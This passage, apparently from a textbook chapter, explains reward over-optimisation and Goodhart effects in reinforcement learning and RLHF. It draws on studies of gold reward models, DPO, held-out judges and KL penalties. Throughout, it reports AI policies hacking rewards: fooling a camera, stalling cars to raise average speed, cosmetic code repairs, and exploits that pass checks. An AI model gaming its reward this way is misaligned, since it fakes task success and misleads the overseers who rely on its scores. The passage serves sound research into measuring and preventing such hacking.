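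Even when errors are light-tailed, stronger optimisation can lower the true value if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other responses get no error. The error averages zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased. Even so, the average true value is about 0.74 among responses that score above 1 and only 0.32 among those that score above 4. More than 99% of the responses that score above 4 have a true value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and true value explains why over-optimisation occurs with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

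### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together.

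Regressional Goodhart is the selection of noise described above. If a designer trains ten policies and keeps the one that scores best on a short, noisy test, that policy will usually do worse on a second test.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to situations where the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. The link between average speed and short commutes in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator can fail this way. In language models, superficial features dominate the score once the policy produces unfamiliar responses, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A designer can estimate ordinary noise from ordinary data and correct for it, but those data may contain no sign of an extremal failure.

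Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Wahi reports a similar case in prompt optimisation, where a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that a judge favoured. This raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

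*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a causal failure in a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its text. The model earned a higher reward but became less accurate on 84 held-out cases. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share in the required format fell by 79 percentage points. This drop accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. The paper also proves that if a reward depends only on surface features and does not penalise missing answers, never committing to an answer is an optimal policy.

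Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the designer's. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. Whether this counts as adversarial depends on the definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and says the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. It also says its results might not hold for more capable models.

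With normal, independent errors, regressional Goodhart can make the true reward lower than the proxy reward suggests, but can't make it fall. With heavy-tailed errors, the true reward can also fall from its peak, though not below its starting level if the errors are independent. Causal Goodhart makes the true reward fall if the useless change displaces something valuable, as the legal model's long responses displaced its answers. If the change does no harm, the true reward is only lower than the proxy suggests. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart can leave the true reward far below its starting level, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be worse than anything the original policy usually did.

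### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define the risk without assuming any particular kind of error. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

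Small details can determine whether a simplified reward is hackable. Suppose the household robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a bedroom at 1.5 and a kitchen at 2. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is then unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen, but the owner values the pair at only 2.5.

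Unhackability is much harder to achieve when the robot can act randomly. With each room worth 1, the proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot always makes the same choice about each room. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else earns 0.6 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time is worth more to the owner, at 1.5, but earns only 0.5 from the proxy.

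Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they order policies identically or one of them is constant. This follows because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two non-constant rewards weight the actions differently enough to order policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, some proxy is unhackable but neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

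The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but a limited optimiser may never make it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", partly because the definition also covers changes that training is very unlikely to reach. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way, although doing so would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward.

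A limited optimiser is likely to miss an error that affects only responses that are improbable at the start of training. Shang and colleagues show, in a simplified setting with exact gradients, that when a proxy differs from the true reward only on such responses, training on either one produces similar policies for a limited time. The starting probability allowed by their guarantee shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run can become harmful in a longer one.

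Suppose a policy gives an honest response with a reward of 0.5 in nearly every attempt, and an exploit with a reward of 1 in one attempt per million. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, the exploit takes about a million steps to dominate. Training on samples is less predictable, because the exploit has no effect until it appears in a rollout, and it may then receive a large advantage. A run with a million rollouts has a 63% chance of sampling the exploit at least once, even if training never makes it more likely.

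### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In a finite task, these points fill a shape with flat walls, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest.

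Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that increases the proxy reward. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that increases the true reward, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a boundary of the set of possible policies, it can only move along that boundary, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

Suppose a coding agent chooses between a real repair, a cosmetic repair and doing nothing. The proxy reward is 0.8 for the real repair, 1 for the cosmetic repair and 0 for doing nothing, while their true values are 1, 0.2 and 0. The table shows how the agent's probabilities change when they start equal and move in the direction that increases the expected proxy reward fastest.

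| Point in training | Real repair | Cosmetic repair | Nothing | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reaching the wall | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first, the agent is idle less often, which improves both rewards. Once it always acts, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing real repairs with cosmetic ones.

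The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the two rewards, and stops before the first update for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that no policy can affect. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees and ‖R‖ is 0.75, so the limit is 0.65. The proxy reward rises by 0.75 per unit of distance before the wall and by 0.14 along it. The rule therefore stops the agent at the wall, where the true reward peaks. Continuing would be safe only if the designer knew that the angle was less than about 11 degrees.

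Along the steepest route, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so later updates are riskier. The stopping rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. If the actual true reward would have kept rising, stopping gives up that improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on small grids, trees and randomly generated tasks, with proxies made by blending pairs of random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of task. The reduction was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Random rewards are not typical of rewards that people write, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

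The rule would be difficult to apply to a large model. The designer would need a reliable upper limit for θ and would have to estimate the policy's movement from rollouts, which can require a lot of compute and give noisy results. If the estimate of θ is too low, training may stop too late.

### Does more optimisation always end in reward hacking?

Some imperfect proxies never cause harm, such as one that differs from the true reward only by a constant. Such proxies are common because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An otherwise perfect reward model can therefore have any constant added to its scores. In tasks with several steps, however, the constant must be added only once per attempt, because adding it at every step may reward the agent for delaying the end.

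Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on how the true reward varies with a response's rank under the proxy. The first four rows of the table illustrate these patterns using best-of-n, with responses whose true reward is either 1 or 0. Each number is the average true reward of the selected response.

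| Proxy ranks of the good responses | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top half except the top 10% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bottom half and the top 1% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Bottom half | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top half, except those between the top 10% and the top 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the true reward rises, falls and then rises again, which matches none of the four shapes. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n, but that conclusion also requires the true reward to change direction at most once as proxy rank rises. A designer therefore cannot assume that the first peak is the highest, or that a fall will be followed by a recovery. The true reward recovers only if responses with even higher proxy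 scores are good again.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, choosing less strictly by score gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from around n = 50. With 50 draws, the chance of including at least one response from the top 5% is 92%. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on preferences labelled by a larger one. With some of these, the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With others, the scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, so any selection lowered the true reward.

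The distance a policy moves is also an unreliable measure of how much it exploits errors in the reward. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely responses, all with a true value of 0, where the proxy wrongly gives the second response a score of 1. One policy moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy. It exploits the error less than before, as its average proxy reward falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a KL divergence of only 0.013, and its average proxy reward rises to 0.40 while its true reward stays at 0.

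A policy's distance from its starting policy limits how much additional error it can exploit. If the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, moving by a KL divergence of d changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). For Wahi's second policy, with M = 1, the limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07. For the first, the limit is an increase of 0.37, but the average error falls by 0.18.

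## Measuring how much optimisation a reward can take

The point at which the true reward starts to fall differs from task to task, so designers usually have to measure it. They can't find it from the proxy reward, which keeps rising past that point. The standard method is to add a second judge that isn't used in training and track its scores as optimisation gets stronger.

### Keeping a judge out of training

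The held-out judge can be a group of people, a larger model or a hidden set of tests. At regular intervals during training, the designer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and has it respond to prompts outside the training set. Both the proxy and the judge score these responses. The turning point is where the judge's average score peaks while the proxy's keeps rising. With best-of-n, the designer can look for this point by increasing n instead of training the policy.

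The judge can be slow or expensive because it scores few responses. A run of 500 steps with 1,000 rollouts each needs 500,000 proxy scores, while judging 500 responses at each of ten checkpoints takes only 5,000 judge scores. The smaller sample makes the judge's average at each checkpoint somewhat noisy. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.045, and a fall of less than 0.13 between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

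Researchers can also use existing preference data to test for over-optimisation. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer brought higher scores from the second. This method avoids the expense of collecting new comparisons, but two models trained on the same kind of comparisons may share errors, which the test would miss.

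### The gold reward model

Fitting a curve to the true reward takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and measured the gold score throughout.

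They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two simple formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. A higher α means a larger gain from the same distance, and a higher β means the gain turns into a loss sooner. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

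Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but it did not extrapolate very far, because drawing 60 times as many responses raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

### Calculating the peak

The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

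d = α/2β, with a score of α²/4β

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a score of β · exp(α/β − 1)

The following example uses invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

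| KL divergence | d | Responses drawn for best-of-n | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | not feasible | | 1.48 |
| 144 | 12 | not feasible | | 1.24 |
| 403 | 20.1 | not feasible | | 0.00 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, so the designer should draw about 147 responses. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(0.6/0.2 − 1) = 7.4. Both curves eventually fall back to the starting policy's score, and optimising beyond that point gives a worse result than not optimising at all.

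### The size of the reward model, its data and the policy

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak score from 1.48 to 3.01 and move the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 403. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as extremal Goodhart, so a lower β would mean that the proxy scores unfamiliar responses more accurately.

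More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and going through the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score after optimisation.

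Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same harm. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. (These runs had no KL penalty, since adding one did not improve the gold score at a given distance.)

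### Stronger policies and sudden failures

The gold-model curves are smooth, so a designer watching them gets some warning of a decline. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much more abrupt failures. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and trained policies of different sizes on each, with parameter counts that differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

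| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall with larger models? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
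| Covid policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

In the merging-traffic case, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Small models learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the road. Models above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road instead. If 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one stands still, the average speed is 28.5, compared with 27 if merging slows all 20 cars to that speed. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when one car stays stuck, but commuting time rises sharply because the people in that car never arrive.

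The opposite happened in Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger models shot less, but they flew more skilfully, survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Still, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

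Pan and colleagues also varied optimisation strength in three other ways. On a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Larger models had not lowered it. Letting traffic policies choose their acceleration more precisely reduced the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the Covid task, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly. Testing a reward under only one kind of stronger optimisation can therefore miss failures that another kind would cause.

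The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most tasks, including several in which the true reward fell, so checking that the two agree on ordinary rollouts would not have exposed these flaws. However, the count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more overall, but a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

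### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train a language model on preference comparisons without first training a reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The policy itself then implies a reward:

r(x, y) = c · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

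Here π_ref is the reference policy and c controls how far the policy may move. These methods have no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect them to avoid over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these algorithms can over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of c. GPT-4, the held-out judge, compared each summary with one from the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the policy could move far, it often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

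The comparisons cover only a tiny part of all possible responses, so they leave too much undetermined. Suppose one person prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference policy treats A and B alike, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could have the same probability close to zero, with almost all the probability going to a response C that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to responses outside the data.

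The gold-model formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data thus support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but do not favour either formula.

### Later evidence on reward models

Newer experiments mostly confirm that larger reward models and more data postpone over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy produced new responses, a 7-billion-parameter judge compared them, and they retrained a small proxy reward model on the comparisons. In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200, which best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to reach. In the fourth round,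 the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and larger proxies did better than smaller ones. Improvements flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

These results also test a prediction from the gold-model formula. If optimisation covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same α and β, the total score is

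k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from k rounds of retraining the reward model is βd log k. In the invented example, four rounds would add 2.05 to the peak score of 1.48. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but retraining helped Wolf and colleagues most when they returned to the original policy every time. When they continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

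Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write their verdicts as text. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters supplied the training signal for creative writing. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The held-out judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on stories.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the highest rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. So it can be worth using a reward model larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, as the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion one.

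In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual rating scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460. Many of the other runs peaked in about the last 40 recorded steps, so their real turning points may come later. Some were clearly under-optimised. In one set of runs, allowing the policy to move further from the reference policy raised the best rating from 357 to 1,122.

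A reward model's accuracy before policy training has been a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But in the 2026 experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only ones at every size and still produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one judge, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between the accuracy of the reward implied by a DPO policy and how often the policy's summaries won.

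### Later evidence on policy size

The early finding that policy size hardly matters has not held up as a general rule. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. These are training steps rather than distances, so the result does not directly contradict the gold-model experiments, but training the largest policy on the smallest one's schedule would have continued far too long.

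Larger models can also over-optimise less than smaller ones. In the summarisation experiments, the smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Yao and colleagues also found less reward hacking in larger models when they trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. They compared two rewards. The first strongly favoured refusing and ignored whether the answer was correct, while the second also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

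| Model size (parameters) | Hacking rate, answer ignored | Hacking rate, answer checked | Share of responses worse than before training, answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

With the reward that ignored the answer, the 2-billion-parameter model's proxy reward rose steadily while the held-out judge's rating fell, ending almost a point below the starting model's on a ten-point scale. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were still worse than before training. Checking the answer made the average change positive at every size, but many responses still became worse. At 8 billion parameters, the average change was +0.01, and more than four in ten responses had become worse.

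In several settings, hacking was even more common among responses whose proxy reward had increased than among all responses. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures rather than just leaving old ones in place.

A larger policy can be better at finding a loophole, as in the traffic task, or at doing the actual task, as in Riverraid. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much reward a policy can get without exploiting a loophole.

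### When the held-out judge is wrong

A held-out judge reveals over-optimisation only if it does not share the proxy's errors. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator solely on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its description. They also tracked the scores ICT and HP, which each predict human preferences with about 88% accuracy, and HPS, which does so with 73%.

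| Training step | CLIP (proxy) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Someone using ICT as the held-out judge would have seen steady improvement, while someone using HP would have had reason to stop at around step 200. The two judges are about equally accurate on ordinary images, so that accuracy would not have shown which one to trust.

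Many reward models share some of the same errors. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with several rewards and found distorted objects and duplicated limbs under all of them. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image that had such defects with one that did not. HPS preferred the intact image in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in only 42%. The best of the eight existing reward models reached 68%. Combining HPS with an object detector made training more stable but did not remove the defects, since neither reliably penalises them.

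The 2022 gold model also made mistakes. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, one policy with best-of-10 gave the correct answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With best-of-30,000 the policy answered a pothole, and the gold model scored that higher, at 0.55. In the creative-writing experiments, 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy opened with the same line. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by verdict-only and reasoning judges, and chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42, which is no clear preference. Reading a sample of responses at each checkpoint is a simple way to notice such problems.

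### What a small run can predict

A small run is most useful when the full run will use the same proxy, starting policy and algorithm and will simply last longer. Dividing each true score by d turns the formula for reinforcement learning into a straight line:

R/d = α − β log d

Two checkpoints are enough in principle to estimate α and β, but the estimated peak is very sensitive to noise. In the invented example, the true scores at d = 1 and d = 2 are 0.60 and 0.92. If the judge's average at d = 2 is 0.95 instead, the predicted peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 to 105, and if it is 0.89, the peak moves to 29. Errors of this size are normal with 500 responses per checkpoint. The curve is flat near its peak, though, so stopping at either wrong estimate would still give a score within 7% of the best.

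Differences between reward models also seem to carry over fairly well from small runs to larger ones. If more preference data or a larger reward model raises the true score in a small run, it will probably do so in a larger one, as long as the designer compares the optimised policies rather than the reward models' accuracy.

The number of safe training steps in one experiment does not carry over to another, even with the same reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that with HPS as the reward, image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the scores kept rising. When Hong and colleagues trained a different image model on HPS, training collapsed only after about 1,200 steps.

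Changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the model. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal and deducted 1 point for anything else. GRPO had hacking rates of 48 to 53% across model sizes, while RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, had rates of 67 to 68%. DAPO's rate was 67.2% on the 2-billion-parameter model, about the same as RLOO's, but 45.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model, the lowest of the three. Someone choosing an algorithm for the larger model from tests on the smaller one would therefore have rejected DAPO.

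A smooth curve also cannot predict a strategy that the small policy never uses. The small traffic models merged normally, and nothing in their scores indicated that larger ones would block the slip road. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and they propose detectors for unusual policies as an additional check. Before moving to a much larger model, a designer can repeat the measurement at one or two sizes in between to narrow the range in which a sudden change could go unnoticed.

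## Limiting the optimiser: penalties, stopping rules and selection

Once designers know roughly how far they can optimise a reward, they need a way to keep the optimiser within that limit. They can penalise the policy for changing, stop training early, select less strictly among sampled responses or lower the scores of doubtful responses. Each method also blocks some real improvement. The amount can be calculated in the following example, where a policy has three possible responses to a prompt.

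| Response | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The proxy is right about the first two responses and badly wrong about the third. The average true reward is

0.5 + 0.3 · P(good) − 0.5 · P(exploit)

At the start this is 0.53. Always giving the good response would raise it to 0.8, while optimising the proxy without limit would lower it to 0.

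### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the optimiser maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. In practice, the training program subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response, so a response that is twice as likely as under the reference policy loses 0.69β.

At the optimum, the reward after this subtraction is the same for every response. If it were not, shifting probability towards the response with the higher value would improve the result. Solving for π gives

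π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, but the proxy dominates when β is small.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
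| 0.2 | 66.4% | 32.7% | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.09 | 22.9% | 70.5% | 6.6% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 63.5% | 35.0% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 88.8% | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.68, near β = 0.09, where the policy achieves only a little over half of the possible gain. A penalty of β = 1 prevents almost all of the possible improvement, and β = 0.05 leaves the policy slightly worse than before training.

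With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing responses have the same r, so the penalised optimum keeps them in their original proportions. If the starting policy passes a check legitimately in 8% of attempts and through an exploit in 2%, one in five passing responses is still an exploit at the optimum, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the KL penalty as "not a free defense" because it ties the model to this original mix. In one of its experiments, training with a weak penalty made exploits rarer among the passing responses. Raising β to 0.3 reversed this and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

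*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score, which stood for the true reward, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but had no measurable benefit for the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

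Later results are mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left out the penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) eliminated over-optimisation with a single reward model by using a penalty weight of 0.2, but the policy then performed significantly worse.

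Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found the KL penalty more useful in some experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and its answers beat reference answers in 44.2% of comparisons without the penalty and 52.8% with it. They stopped both runs early, so the penalty helped beyond early stopping alone. But on school mathematics, where a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. A plausible reading is that a KL penalty helps when the reward is easy to exploit and mostly slows learning when the reward is reliable. Several developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, though others keep it for stability.

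### Early stopping

With early stopping, the designer saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one that a held-out judge rates highest. This needs no change to the reward or the algorithm.

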